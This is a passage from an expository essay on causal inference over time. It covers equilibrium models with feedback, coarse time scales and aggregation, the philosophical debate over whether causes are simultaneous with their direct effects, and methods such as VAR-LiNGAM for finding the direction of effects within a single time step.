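$$Q_1 = \frac{Q_2}{2}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{3 + Q_1}{2}$$

and the masses come to rest at 1 and 2. If someone clamps the second mass at 2.4, the first comes to rest at 1.2. If someone clamps the first at 1.2, the second comes to rest at 2.1. There are arrows in both directions, and each is correct about the intervention it represents. (For springs of unequal stiffness, the published formula has a misprint in the denominator, which should be the combined stiffness of the two springs attached to the mass.) The model leaves out how fast the masses come to rest, and systems with quite different dynamics can share the same structural equations.

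Some systems have no equilibrium model of this kind because they never settle. In the standard model of predators and prey, for example, the numbers of wolves and rabbits rise and fall forever. Fixing the number of wolves does not always make the system settle. If a gamekeeper holds the wolves above a critical number, the rabbits die out, but below that number the rabbits multiply without limit. Mooij and colleagues wrongly say that the rabbits die out for almost any fixed number of wolves.

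Feedback also makes it harder to say which way the arrows should point. *Reintroducing Dynamics into Static Causal Models* (Weinberger 2019) discusses a bathtub example from Iwasaki and Simon. Water flows in at a constant rate, and greater depth increases the pressure at the drain, which makes the water flow out faster. Suppose the inflow is 10 litres a minute and the outflow is half the depth in centimetres, so that the depth settles at 20. If someone doubles the size of the drain, the outflow jumps to 20 litres, the water falls to a depth of 10, and the outflow returns to 10. The size of the drain therefore affects depth in the long run, but not outflow. Simon's method for ordering equilibrium equations gives the graph inflow → outflow → pressure → depth, with another arrow from the drain to pressure. The arrows between outflow, pressure and depth are the reverse of those in the system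 while the water level is changing.

Weinberger concedes that this graph is "far from intuitive" but reports that Dash found in 2003, using simulations, that it is the graph one would infer from slow sampling. It correctly predicts the effect of changing the drain. But it has no arrow out of depth, so it does not predict that the outflow rises to 15 when someone keeps the depth at 30 by adding or removing water. Mooij and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling each equilibrium equation with the variable whose rate of change it sets to zero. The requirement that inflow equal outflow comes from the equation for depth, so an intervention on depth removes that requirement. However, the labels come from the dynamics, and a list of settled values does not include them.

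None of this requires a cause to act without delay. Weinberger distinguishes two readings of simultaneous equations. On the "limit" reading, a cause acts over arbitrarily short intervals. On the "steady-state" reading, which Weinberger prefers, the present value of $x$ stands in for the earlier value that caused the present value of $y$. This works if $x$ has not changed in the meantime and $y$ has had time to respond fully.

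### When the cause keeps changing

This view assumes that outside influences stay constant while a system settles, which they seldom do. Fisher admitted that this "appears a strong assumption", but thought economists made it implicitly whenever they ignored what happened within an observation period. Fan and colleagues consider it too strong. It would suit measurement error, which arises once per observation, but noise in a causal model also represents unmeasured causes that vary from moment to moment.

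In the two-variable system, the settled values of $x$ and $y$ have a correlation of 0.75 if $u$ and $v$ are constant within each interval but independent between intervals. If $u$ and $v$ instead change independently at every step, simultaneous readings of $x$ and $y$ have a correlation of zero, even though the weights are the same. Averaging over many steps brings the correlation back to 0.75, because it turns lagged weights into same-time weights even when the noise varies. For a linear system, then, the coarse view doesn't need Fisher's assumption for averages over many steps, but it does for single readings.

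Two recent papers connect the VAR to an equilibrium model. *A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time* (2024) shows that any stable VAR has a linear same-time counterpart with the same causal graph and the same long-run distribution. The same-time model's matrix is the sum of the VAR's lag matrices. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) restates the result for interventions, where changing the VAR and letting it settle should give the same distribution as making the change in the same-time model.

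The temperature and ice cream example shows why this needs care. Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018), in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, analyse a system of this form, in which $x$ affects $y$ but not the reverse:

$$x_{t+1} = \alpha x_t + e_{1,t}, \qquad y_{t+1} = \beta x_t + \gamma y_t + e_{2,t}$$

Among readings taken at the same moment, a unit difference in $x$ is associated with a difference of $\alpha\beta/(1-\alpha\gamma)$ in $y$. If someone sets every value of $x$ one unit higher, $y$ rises by $\beta/(1-\gamma)$. For temperature and sales, with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0$, these numbers are 0.4 and 0.8. The observed weight understates the intervention's effect because a warm moment is only weak evidence that the moment before was warm, whereas the intervention makes both warm.

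The two weights agree only in the limit $\alpha = 1$, when temperature hardly changes from one step to the next. This gives Fisher's assumption some support for causes that change slowly, but how slowly they must change also depends on the effect's memory. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the observed weight is 99% of the correct one if sales have no memory, but only 91% if $\gamma = 0.9$.

A same-time model can reproduce both the observed 0.4 and the effect of 0.8 if its noise terms are correlated, by about $-0.34$ in this example. The correlation acts like a latent common cause, although none exists at the fine scale. But if someone holds temperature constant, sales have a variance of 1 in the lagged system and still 1.85 in the same-time model. If someone instead adds a constant amount of warmth at every step, the two models give exactly the same results, because only the averages change. Whether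 a coarse model is correct therefore depends partly on the kind of intervention.

Janzing and colleagues found a way to make observation and intervention agree by comparing weighted sums of $x$ and $y$ instead of single readings, with weights chosen to match. For a single reading of $y$, the right sum gives the previous value of $x$ a weight of $\beta$, the one before it $\beta\gamma$, the one before that $\beta\gamma^2$, and so on. These weights add up to $\beta/(1-\gamma)$. (The article swaps $\beta$ and $\gamma$ partway through and misprints this total.) The sum contains everything about the history of $x$ that matters for $y$. Any two interventions that give the sum the same value have the same effect on $y$, so one can speak of intervening on the sum without specifying the value of $x$ at each step.

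In the ice cream example, where sales have no memory, a day's sales correspond to the temperatures in a 24-hour window that starts and ends ten minutes before the day does. With that shift, a same-time weight of 0.8 is exactly right for both observation and intervention. If sales do have memory, warmth late in the day counts for less, because much of its effect falls on the next day, and warmth from the previous evening also counts. Calculating how much the temperature at each time counts requires the fine-scale values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which an analyst with only daily data may not have.

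It is also awkward that $x$ and $y$ need different weights. Waves avoid this, because shifting a wave in time changes only its phase. If $X_\nu$ and $Y_\nu$ are the parts of the two series that oscillate $\nu$ times per step, then over a long window

$$Y_\nu \approx \frac{\beta e^{2\pi i\nu}}{1-\gamma e^{2\pi i\nu}}\,X_\nu + \text{noise}$$

and the error of the approximation shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the window's length. An intervention on one frequency of $x$ affects only the same frequency of $y$. With $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a very slow swing in temperature produces a swing in sales 1.6 times as large, but for a temperature that alternates between warm and cool at every step the factor is only 0.53. A coarse model with a single weight of 1.6 describes the slow swings well and greatly overstates the effect of rapid ones.

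### What a coarse intervention means

The instruction "raise today's average temperature by one degree" leaves out when the warming happens. Suppose each extra degree during a ten-minute step adds 0.8 units to ice cream sales six hours later. Adding two degrees from midnight to noon raises the day's sales by about 115 units. Adding two degrees from noon to midnight raises the daily average by the same amount, but only half of the extra sales fall on the same day. If the effect takes just ten minutes, the extra same-day sales under the two schedules differ by little more than 1%. The coarse instruction is therefore usually clear enough when effects are quick and proportional to their causes. It fails if people buy ice cream only above a certain temperature, since a mild day and a day with a cold morning and a hot afternoon can have the same average temperature but different sales.

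Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* that the same problem affects causal graphs in general. (A DAG is a directed acyclic graph, one in which no path of arrows returns to its starting point.) For example, the graph aspirin → headache implies that taking aspirin can change a later headache. But because the graph doesn't include times, the missing arrow from headache to aspirin could mean either that headaches never lead people to take aspirin, which is false, or only that a headache cannot affect an aspirin already taken.

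They propose to define each variable by the moments it covers and how it combines them. A variable can be a single reading, a reading at a randomly chosen moment, or an average over several moments. An average of $x$ causes an average of $y$ if any reading in the first affects any reading in the second. Since causes come before effects, two variables can form a cycle only if at least one of them covers more than one moment. If every reading of one variable comes before every reading of the other, their order in time rules out a cycle. If the readings overlap in time, as they do for today's average temperature and today's ice cream sales, a researcher needs a substantive reason to rule out feedback. Such a reason is easy to give in this example but harder to give for prices and sales.

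The choice of period can even reverse an arrow. Reisach and colleagues suppose that poor sleep soon leads to more caffeine, and that caffeine affects sleep later. A short-term model then has an arrow from sleep to caffeine. A long-term model has an arrow from caffeine to sleep, with earlier sleep as a latent common cause of caffeine and later sleep. A model that averages sleep over the whole period has arrows both ways. Each graph is correct for its own variables, which supports the coarse view, but caffeine and sleep have no single correct graph.

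Another of their examples is more damaging to this view. Aspirin cures a headache two hours later, and a headache at eight hours causes absence from work at ten hours. The early headache has no effect on the later one. If the data contain only the average of the two headaches, the coarse graph is aspirin → headache → absence, and each arrow on its own is correct. But giving someone aspirin doesn't affect absence, because the headache it cures is not the one that keeps people at home. A standard search algorithm would do even worse. Because aspirin and absence are independent and both are related to headache, it would classify headache as their common effect and draw an arrow from absence back to the headaches that came before it.

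Boeken and Mooij (2026), in *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations*, agree that models which leave time unspecified are "inherently ambiguous". Their framework allows graphs with cycles, and an intervention specifies the whole course of a variable over time. This suits experiments such as disabling a gene in a bacterium, which keeps the gene's product at zero throughout, so there is only one course to specify. But many courses of temperature give the same daily average, so the effect on sales of intervening on that average is well defined only if all of those courses would produce the same sales, or if the analyst says how likely each one is.

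## The view that causes are simultaneous with their direct effects

Granger thought that the true lag is never zero, and the equilibrium models above do not require it to be zero. Some philosophers hold that the lag between a cause and its direct effect is always zero. Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* contains two of the standard examples, a stove that warms a room and a ball that dents the cushion it lies on. Clay's *Russell and the Temporal Contiguity of Causes and Effects* quotes Kant's claim that "the majority of efficient causes in nature are simultaneous with their effects". Kant's reason was that the effect would never have arisen if its cause had stopped an instant earlier.

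*Causation as Simultaneous and Continuous* (Huemer and Kovitz, 2003) gives more everyday cases. A railway engine pulls a caboose, the last wagon of the train, and the two seem to move together. One end of a seesaw goes down as the other goes up. Someone moves one end of a pencil, and the other end moves too.

The usual reply is that each example involves a small, unnoticed delay. No material is perfectly rigid, so the coupling stretches a little before the caboose starts to move. A push travels along a pencil at the speed of sound in wood, so the far end moves some tens of microseconds after the near end. On this account, the motions of the engine and caboose overlap for nearly the whole journey, but each stage of the engine's motion causes a slightly later stage of the caboose's. Kline (1980), in *Are There Cases of Simultaneous Causation?*, complained that many writers had taken such cases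 for granted. Kline's abstract, in PhilArchive's *Results for 'Simultaneous causation'*, adds that all such cases conflict with special relativity.

This reply does not yet refute Huemer and Kovitz, because their claim is about direct effects, and the engine acts on the caboose indirectly, through the coupling. They look for direct causation in the laws of classical physics, where the force on a body at a given time determines its acceleration at that time. The caboose starts late because the pull takes time to travel along the coupling, but each piece of the coupling accelerates while something is pulling on it.

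### The argument from continuous time

Huemer and Kovitz also give an argument that does not depend on examples. Its first premise is that time is continuous, so there are more instants between any two instants and no instant has a next one. Its second premise is that nothing acts directly across a gap in time, because a cause cannot directly influence anything at a time when the cause does not exist.

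Hume accepted the second premise but not the first. He argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that time consists of indivisible moments, each followed by another. If so, a cause can have its effect at the very next moment, as variables in a VAR do. This is impossible in continuous time, where no moment comes immediately after another.

Suppose, then, that A is a direct cause of B and that B comes after A. Huemer and Kovitz go through four cases:

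- A and B are both instantaneous. If they occur at different instants, some stretch of time lies between them, and A acts across it. If no time lies between them, they occur at the same instant.
- A and B both last for some time. Say that A lasts from 2:00 to 2:10 and B from 2:10 to 2:20. If A directly affects the second half of B, it acts across a gap of at least five minutes. If it does not, then A directly causes at most the part of B that it borders on, and not B as a whole.
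- A is instantaneous and B lasts for some time. The same objection applies to the later part of B.
- A lasts for some time and B is instantaneous. Either the first half of A acts across a gap, or it contributes nothing directly, in which case A as a whole is not the direct cause.

In the second case, the same question arises for the part of B that remains, then for half of that part, and so on without end. However short the remaining part, most of it is still some distance from A. On Hume's view the halving would stop at an indivisible event, but continuous time has no such events.

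The philosopher Paul Horwich tried to keep causes ahead of their effects by letting the state at each time determine the state an infinitesimal moment later. Huemer and Kovitz answer that standard mathematics has no infinitesimal moments. It defines a rate of change as the limit of ratios of finite differences as the time interval shrinks. They conclude that a direct cause cannot precede its effect and so must be simultaneous with it. This follows only if B has a direct cause, an assumption made in all four cases.

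### Chains, collisions and the direction of causation

Hume objected that if a cause is simultaneous with its effect, and that effect with its own effect, then the whole chain happens at one moment and nothing can ever cause anything later. Huemer and Kovitz accept this for indivisible events, but on their view causes and effects are processes that take time, and a cause governs the rate at which something changes. For example, a force of 2 newtons acting on a 1-kilogram body for 3 seconds changes its velocity by 6 metres per second over those same 3 seconds. Meanwhile, the body's motion changes its position relative to other bodies, which changes the forces.

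The length of the processes does not by itself answer Hume, because if a process that runs from 2:00 to 2:10 directly causes only processes that also run from 2:00 to 2:10, the chain never gets past 2:10. Accumulation extends the chain. The body keeps the speed it has gained, so its velocity after three seconds depends on the force that acted on it after one second. Defenders of the view must explain this causal connection between different times using only direct links between simultaneous causes and effects. Ehring (1985), in *Simultaneous Causation and Causal Chains*, argued that defenders of universal simultaneous causation can neither reconcile it with extended chains nor plausibly deny that such chains exist, according to PhilArchive.

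Robin Le Poidevin raised a different difficulty in *Change, Cause and Contradiction* (1991), based on a principle of reciprocity, which holds that in any interaction the cause changes as a direct result of producing its effect. Suppose a billiard ball with a momentum of 1 hits an identical ball at rest, so that the first ball stops and the second moves off with a momentum of 1. If the first ball's initial momentum is the cause, the second ball's final momentum is the effect, and the two are simultaneous, then the total momentum at that moment is 2, although conservation of momentum allows only 1.

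Huemer and Kovitz reply that a collision takes a short time, during which one ball's momentum falls as the other's rises. Halfway through, each might have half the total momentum. The direct connection is between the two rates of change, and the initial momentum of one ball causes the final momentum of the other only through the collision.

Le Poidevin's other example is the ball on the cushion. The ball presses with a force $F$ and compresses the cushion, the compressed cushion pushes back harder, and the ball must exert an additional force $R$ in return. If all this is simultaneous, the ball exerts a force of $F$ and a force of $F + R$ at the same moment. But while the ball is sinking in, its force keeps changing and equals $F$ for only an instant, which is too short to compress anything. Huemer and Kovitz therefore take the cause to be the varying force over an interval, and the effect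 to be the compression during the same interval. Both replies work, but they change what counts as a direct cause. Most people would call one ball's arrival the cause of the other's departure, but on this view the two are only indirectly connected.

Without an order in time, it is also harder to tell which of two things is the cause. Huemer and Kovitz hold that the arrangement of bodies causes forces and accelerations, and not the reverse. Part of their reason is intuitive, since a force is a push, and a push seems the right sort of thing to cause motion. They also point out that the arrangement fixes the accelerations, whereas accelerations are not sufficient causes of arrangements because the same acceleration can occur in very different surroundings. For example, a falling stone and a car whose driver steps on the gas pedal can both accelerate at 9.8 metres per second per second.

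Russell (1912), in *On the Notion of Cause*, pointed out that this kind of asymmetry can depend on how one describes the cause and the effect. A man's death has many possible causes, but a dose of arsenic has many possible effects if the effect is the whole state of the world five minutes later. Huemer and Kovitz likewise compare the arrangement of a whole system with the acceleration of a single body.

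Their test gives no direction for the colliding balls, where the two rates of change are equal and opposite and each determines the other. Hansson Wahlberg (2017), in *Meso-level Objects, Powers, and Simultaneous Causation*, asks what makes it true that the first ball transfers momentum to the second. For an observer who travels alongside the first ball at its initial speed, the second ball arrives with momentum and the first receives it. Granger's instantaneous causality has a similar weakness, since it holds in both directions or in neither.

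### Causes as powers

Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum reached the same view of timing from a theory about properties. In *Getting Causes from Powers* (2011), they hold that an object's properties are powers, such as the power of sugar to dissolve, and that powers produce effects when they meet suitable partners. When someone drops a sugar cube into water and it dissolves, Mumford and Anjum take the cause to be the sugar's being in the water, rather than the earlier drop. They take the effect to be the sugar's dissolving, rather than its final dissolved state. The dissolving begins immediately and goes on for as long as the cause does. In their terminology, an earlier process never causes a later one but only "enables" it, by leaving behind powers that may take part in the later process.

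Proponents' main argument is that if an effect does not begin as soon as all its causes are in place, something else must make it begin later. That factor should have been counted as a cause too, and the effect begins as soon as it is present.

Hansson Wahlberg replies that a cause and its effect need not be either simultaneous or separated by a gap in time. Suppose the cause lasts from 2:00 to 2:10, including 2:10 itself, and the effect occupies every instant after 2:10 up to 2:20, so that it has no first instant. The two then don't overlap, and there is no time between them.

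Silva, in *Making Sense of Simultaneity*, a reply to Hansson Wahlberg, finds it hard to see how anything could produce an effect that has no first moment. But smooth motion has this feature on any theory of causation. If a body is at rest until 2:10 and then moves off smoothly, there is no first instant at which it is away from its starting point. Clay raises the more awkward question of what decides whether the instant 2:10 belongs to the cause or to the effect, since no measurement could settle it. The proposal also does not answer Huemer and Kovitz's second case, because it closes the gap between cause and effect as wholes but leaves the second half of the effect five minutes away from the cause.

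Silva's main argument for simultaneity is that if a cause came before its effect, something could intervene and stop the effect, so the cause could occur without it. When the two begin together, there is no time for anything to intervene. Taking sugar out of a liquid while it is dissolving changes how much of it dissolves, but does not undo the causation that has already taken place.

The argument also has a gap. If an effect does not occur at the same time as its cause, it does not follow that the effect never occurs. A letter posted on Monday can still arrive on Wednesday. Something could have stopped the letter on Tuesday, but that possibility is absurd only if a cause must guarantee its effect, which Mumford and Anjum themselves deny.

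Hansson Wahlberg raises further objections to the powers theory of Mumford and Anjum, who regard momentum as a power that one billiard ball passes to another. He argues that a ball can pass on only momentum it still has, so if the second ball receives it at the same moment, there is again too much momentum. Huemer and Kovitz can relate one ball's loss to the other's gain, but Mumford and Anjum deny that a loss or an absence can cause anything. They might say that the first ball acts through the momentum it has left, but Hansson Wahlberg answers that it would have none left after the last step of the transfer. This is convincing if momentum passes in separate steps. However, a continuous transfer has no last step, and the first ball has some momentum at every instant until the end.

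A more serious objection is that simultaneous causes do not explain how anything develops. The obvious reason the sugar cube is half its original size at the halfway point is that the water has been dissolving it since it fell in, but this makes something earlier the cause of something later. If Mumford and Anjum reject such causes, they have to accept the state of the sugar at each moment as a brute fact. Solubility also becomes hard to understand, because nothing can dissolve even partly in an instant, so a power to dissolve has to be a power to bring about something that takes time.

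Silva replies that sugar cubes and other objects are substances, which by their nature persist through time, and that causal processes extend beyond a single instant because they take place in substances. This might explain why there is still sugar in the glass at the halfway point, but not why half of the cube is left rather than a quarter, which depends on how long the water has been dissolving it.

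*The Case for Widespread Simultaneous Causation* (2018), by Cei Maslen, criticizes that case despite its title. In the abstract on PhilArchive, Maslen concludes that the arguments of Huemer and Kovitz and of Mumford and Anjum are mistaken because they overlook two common pictures of causation, which Maslen calls the Standard Modern Picture and the Contiguous Extended Picture. The second name suggests causes and effects that last for some time and meet at a boundary, as in Hansson Wahlberg's proposal. A defender of that picture would still need to answer the halving argument.

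### Chains without direct causes

One answer is to deny that there are any direct causes. There may always be another cause between any cause and its effect. Causes would then come before their effects without acting across an empty gap, and none of Huemer and Kovitz's four cases would apply, since each begins with a direct cause. Hansson Wahlberg mentions this option and refers to the philosopher D. H. Mellor.

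A cooling cup of tea illustrates how such a chain can work. Suppose the tea is 60 degrees warmer than the room at 2:00 and loses half of this excess every ten minutes. The excess passes through about 50.5 degrees at 2:02:30 and about 42.4 degrees at 2:05 before reaching 30 degrees at 2:10. The ten-minute factor of 0.5 is the product of two five-minute factors of about 0.707, and each interval can be divided again without reaching a shortest step. Huemer and Kovitz also need such chains. In their reply to Le Poidevin, they say that a causal intermediary always lies between one ball's momentum during the collision and the other's momentum at a later time.

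Russell started from the same premise about time as Huemer and Kovitz but drew the opposite conclusion. Suppose an effect begins as soon as its cause ends. If the cause changes while it lasts, only its later part is next to the effect, and the earlier part could have been different without changing the effect. The same is true of the earlier part of what remains, and so on, so one never arrives at the true cause. If the cause does not change, it is hard to believe that it would suddenly produce the effect after "existing placidly for some time". Russell inferred that if there are causes at all, a finite stretch of time must separate them from their effects.

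On this view, a cause has its effects after it has ceased to exist. Russell saw nothing wrong with that. He thought the idea that a cause must be present to "operate" comes from thinking of causes as acts of will. His position directly contradicts Huemer and Kovitz's second premise.

But Russell thought the gap created a new problem. Suppose someone puts a penny in a ticket machine, and an earthquake upsets the machine before the ticket comes out. To guarantee the ticket, the cause would have to include the surroundings, and the more it includes, the less likely it is to happen again. Russell wanted philosophers to give up the word "cause".

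Neither difficulty rules out a chain without direct causes. The earthquake changes the states between the penny and the ticket, and the ticket depends on those states. The earlier part of a cause that shrinks without limit makes no difference only if one holds the later part fixed. In a chain $a \to b \to c$, $a$ and $c$ are independent given $b$, but changing $a$ still changes $c$. Russell's argument does rule out a last, true cause that borders on the effect, but someone who does not believe in direct causes does not need one.

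Pruss (2020) argues in *Continuity of time and causation* that such a chain is a vicious regress. The state at one time causes a later state by means of a state in between, which does so by means of another, and so on. Pruss imagines an assassin who can kill a tyrant only through an endless series of henchmen's deaths, each resulting from the deaths before it. Each death is a means to the tyrant's death, so it matters morally whether any of the victims is innocent. Because an outcome depends on its means, Pruss concludes that an endless series of means is an endless series of dependencies.

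This regress is not clearly vicious. The tea's temperature at 2:10 depends on infinitely many earlier temperatures, but the temperature at 2:00 and the law of cooling determine them all, so each has a basis. If Pruss is right, the regress also counts against Huemer and Kovitz, because their chains across time have just as many intermediate states. It would then support Hume's indivisible moments more than it supports simultaneous causes.

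Huemer and Kovitz could still point to the law of cooling, under which the tea's rate of cooling at each instant is proportional to its excess temperature at that instant. At 2:00 the excess is 60 degrees and the rate is about 4.2 degrees a minute, so the excess looks like a direct cause of the rate and simultaneous with it. However, on their own account a rate of change is a fact about temperatures at nearby times, including times just after 2:00. If so, part of the supposed effect comes later than its cause. Their argument from continuous time therefore depends on treating rates of change as effects in their own right. Someone who doesn't treat them that way can hold that causes precede their effects without any gaps between them.

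### Simultaneous causes and daily figures

This dispute has little bearing on how to read a same-time correlation in daily data. Even if Huemer and Kovitz are right, direct effects are changes spread over time that need time to add up. Heat leads to an ice cream sale through a long series of physical and mental processes. Each process may be simultaneous with its direct cause, but the sale still comes later than the heat, even if both fall in the same daily record.

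The day's warmth can also cause the day's sales without any simultaneous link between their parts. Lewis (1986), *Postscripts to "Causation"*, describes piecemeal causation, in which one long process may be a cause of another because every part of the second depends on some part of the first, even if the second as a whole does not depend on the first as a whole. In the temperature and sales system above, each sale can depend on the warmth of a slightly earlier moment, while the two processes occupy almost the same hours.

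Simultaneous causation can also exist without any same-time correlation. Suppose a room is perfectly insulated except for one wall, through which heat flows in a smooth daily cycle. It flows in fastest at noon and out equally fast at midnight. The flow at each instant sets the rate at which the room warms at that instant, so this is a clear case of simultaneous causation in Huemer and Kovitz's sense. The room keeps warming until six in the evening, when the flow reverses. Over whole days, simultaneous readings of heat flow and room temperature have exactly zero correlation. The heat flow is perfectly correlated with the rate of warming, but a thermometer records only the temperature.

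## Giving a direction to effects within one time step

Even if a same-time effect is real at the recorded time step, the data may not show which variable affects which. In the first section, $x \to y$ and $y \to x$ fitted two noise terms with a correlation of 0.5 equally well. The past of each variable can sometimes be used to determine the direction, but not through the covariances alone.

To see this, change the temperature and sales example so that warmth affects sales within the step and sales have some memory:

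$$x_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + e_{1,t}$$
$$y_t = 0.5\,x_t + 0.6\,y_{t-1} + e_{2,t}$$

The noise terms are independent and Gaussian (normally distributed), with variances of 1 and 0.75. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a VAR in which $y_t$ has a weight of 0.25 on $x_{t-1}$ and 0.6 on $y_{t-1}$. Its noise terms, $u_x$ and $u_y$, each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. But a model with the same-time arrow reversed leads to exactly the same VAR:

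$$y_t = 0.25\,x_{t-1} + 0.6\,y_{t-1} + u_y$$
$$x_t = 0.5\,y_t + 0.375\,x_{t-1} - 0.3\,y_{t-1} + w$$

Here $w$ is independent of $u_y$ and has variance 0.75. Variances and covariances completely describe a linear Gaussian process, so no amount of data can distinguish the two models. However, the models predict different results when someone raises $x_t$.

The second model looks contrived because previous sales lower the present temperature by 0.3 directly and raise it by $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ through present sales, so the two effects cancel. Some methods choose a direction by ruling out such coincidences, and others rely on non-Gaussian noise.

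### Testing the residuals

Economists usually begin with the residuals from a fitted VAR, which are estimates of $u_x$ and $u_y$. *Impulse Response Functions Based on a Causal Approach to Residual Orthogonalization* (Swanson and Granger, 1997) proposed testing whether a causal structure for the residuals agrees with the data. The analyst proposes a structure, works out which partial correlations it requires to be zero, and tests those. Breitung and Swanson describe two forms of the test, one using Fisher's $z$ transformation of the partial correlation and the other using the $t$ statistic from a regression of one residual on others.

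The correlation between two variables can't show which one affects the other, because an arrow in either direction allows any correlation. With three variables, a chain $x \to y \to z$ requires the partial correlation of $x$ and $z$ given $y$ to be zero, but a collider $x \to y \leftarrow z$ does not. For example, if $x$ and $z$ are independent causes of $y$ and each has a correlation of 0.5 with it, their partial correlation given $y$ is $-1/3$. With 100 residuals, Fisher's $z$ statistic would typically be about $-3.4$, beyond the usual limit of $\pm 1.96$, so the test would reject the chain.

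The reversed chain and the fork $x \leftarrow y \to z$ imply the same zero. These three structures belong to one Markov equivalence class, which Hasan and colleagues define as a set of graphs with the same conditional independencies. Graphs in a class have the same links, whatever their direction, and the same colliders between unlinked causes. The residual tests can rule out a class but cannot choose between the graphs within it. Swanson and Granger therefore combine the tests with prior economic knowledge to get an ordering that the data do not contradict. They illustrated the method with two economic examples, which cannot show how often it finds the right order. In *Bootstrap Methods for the SVAR*, Demiralp, Hoover and Perez (2006) later proposed repeated resampling to assess the reliability of orders chosen from the data.

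### Using noise that is not Gaussian

The direction of an effect in a linear model can be identified if the noise is not Gaussian. Suppose $u_x$ is either 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, $v$ is another such variable, independent of the first, and $u_y = u_x + v$. Regressing in the wrong direction gives $u_x = 0.5\,u_y + w$. The remainder $w$ is uncorrelated with $u_y$ but still depends on it, since $w$ is always 0 when $u_y$ is 2 or $-2$, and always 1 or $-1$ when $u_y$ is 0. Only the correct direction leaves a remainder that is independent of the predictor. If the variables are Gaussian, zero correlation already implies independence, so both directions pass this test.

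Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, used this idea for data without a time order, and the title gave the method its name, LiNGAM. Hyvärinen, Zhang and colleagues (2010), in *Estimation of a Structural Vector Autoregression Model Using Non-Gaussianity*, extended it to time series with the model

$$\mathbf{x}_t = B_0\mathbf{x}_t + B_1\mathbf{x}_{t-1} + \dots + B_p\mathbf{x}_{t-p} + \mathbf{e}_t$$

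where $B_0$ contains the same-time effects. The noise terms must be non-Gaussian and independent of each other and over time (one of them may be Gaussian), the same-time arrows must not form a cycle, and no latent variable may act on two observed ones. The method, known as VAR-LiNGAM, has four steps:

1. Fit an ordinary VAR by least squares, which gives a matrix $M_\tau$ for each lag $\tau$.
2. Compute the residuals.
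3. Apply LiNGAM to the residuals. This starts with independent component analysis, which looks for weighted sums of the residuals that are independent of one another. These sums are estimates of $\mathbf{e}_t$, in no particular order.
4. Correct the lagged weights with $B_\tau = (I - B_0)M_\tau$.

If the noise in the temperature example were non-Gaussian, the third step would give the sums $u_x$ and $u_y - 0.5\,u_x$. The first contains only the temperature residual, so it must be the noise in temperature, and the second must be the noise in sales. Temperature therefore comes first in the causal order and affects sales within the same time step with a weight of 0.5. The full output is a directed graph with a weight on every arrow, whereas the residual tests give no weights and often don't determine a single graph.

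Hyvärinen and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems of five variables with one lag. They set about 60% of the possible weights to zero and gave the rest sizes between 0.05 and 0.5. The root mean square error of the weights fell from about 0.10 with 100 time points to 0.03 with 1,000. A more elaborate version, which estimates all the weights together and favours zeros, reduced these errors to about 0.06 and 0.01. They did only five runs per setting, and the simulated data met the method's assumptions.

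They argue that those assumptions are often realistic in finance and brain imaging, where the variance of the noise changes over time. Mixing calm and turbulent periods produces more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution has, even if the noise is Gaussian within each period. However, the noise must be far enough from Gaussian for the sample size, and they expect the method to "fail completely" if it is Gaussian or very close to it.

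Hyvärinen and colleagues' study of stock markets also shows how same-time arrows can arise when markets that trade hours apart share a calendar date. In 1,200 daily returns, they found same-day arrows from the Japanese and Hong Kong indices to the Dow Jones, and arrows from the Dow Jones to the next day's returns in both Asian markets. Asian trading comes before American trading on the same date, and the researchers point out that this may be the main reason the effects seem instantaneous. The same-day arrows may have the right direction even though the effects take hours.

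### How a missing same-time effect changes the lagged weights

The fourth step matters even to someone interested only in lagged effects. In the temperature example, the VAR gives the previous temperature a weight of 0.25 in present sales. All of this weight is an indirect effect through the present temperature, $0.5 \times 0.5$. The correction subtracts it, leaving a direct effect of zero.

The total effect of $x_{t-1}$ on $y_t$ is larger than the VAR coefficient of 0.25. Raising $x_{t-1}$ by one unit also raises $y_{t-1}$ by 0.5 within the same time step, and 60% of that increase carries over to $y_t$. The total effect is therefore $0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55$. An analyst who fits a VAR and ignores the same-time effect overestimates the direct effect and underestimates the total effect.

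Hyvärinen and colleagues give an example with three variables in which $x_1$ affects $x_2$ and $x_2$ affects $x_3$, both within the step and with a weight of 1. Each variable keeps 0.9 of its own previous value, and there are no other lagged effects. The VAR shows lagged effects of 0.9 from $x_1$ to $x_2$, from $x_2$ to $x_3$ and from $x_1$ to $x_3$, although $x_1$ has no direct effect on $x_3$ at any lag. They also prove that if all effects, same-time and lagged, follow a single causal order, the VAR's weights follow it too, so ignoring same-time effects can add false links but cannot reverse the order.

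A researcher may also want to estimate lagged effects without determining the direction of effects within a time step. For this case, *Nonparametric causal inference from observational time series through marginal integration* (Li, Ernest and Bühlmann, 2016) gives a cautious procedure that guards against false causal claims and does not require the causal graph.

### Using each variable's past

Time order can give a same-time effect a direction even when the noise is Gaussian. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2012), in *Causal Inference on Time Series using Structural Equation Models*, whose revised version appeared in 2013, proved that the data determine the full graph, including the same-time arrows, under three conditions:

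- Every series depends directly on its own past.
- The summary graph has no cycles between different variables.
- The distribution is faithful to the full graph, meaning that every conditional independence comes from the arrows and none from effects that happen to cancel.

They also assume independent noise terms, which excludes latent common causes.

The proof starts from the fact that time fixes the direction of lagged arrows, so two candidate graphs can differ only in their same-time arrows. Suppose the true arrow is $x_t \to y_t$. Because $y$ depends on its own past, some earlier $y$ also has an arrow to $y_t$. That earlier $y$ has no link to $x_t$, since such a link would create a cycle in the summary graph. So $y_t$ is a collider between two unlinked causes. Every graph in the Markov equivalence class has the same colliders of this kind, so they all contain $x_t \to y_t$.

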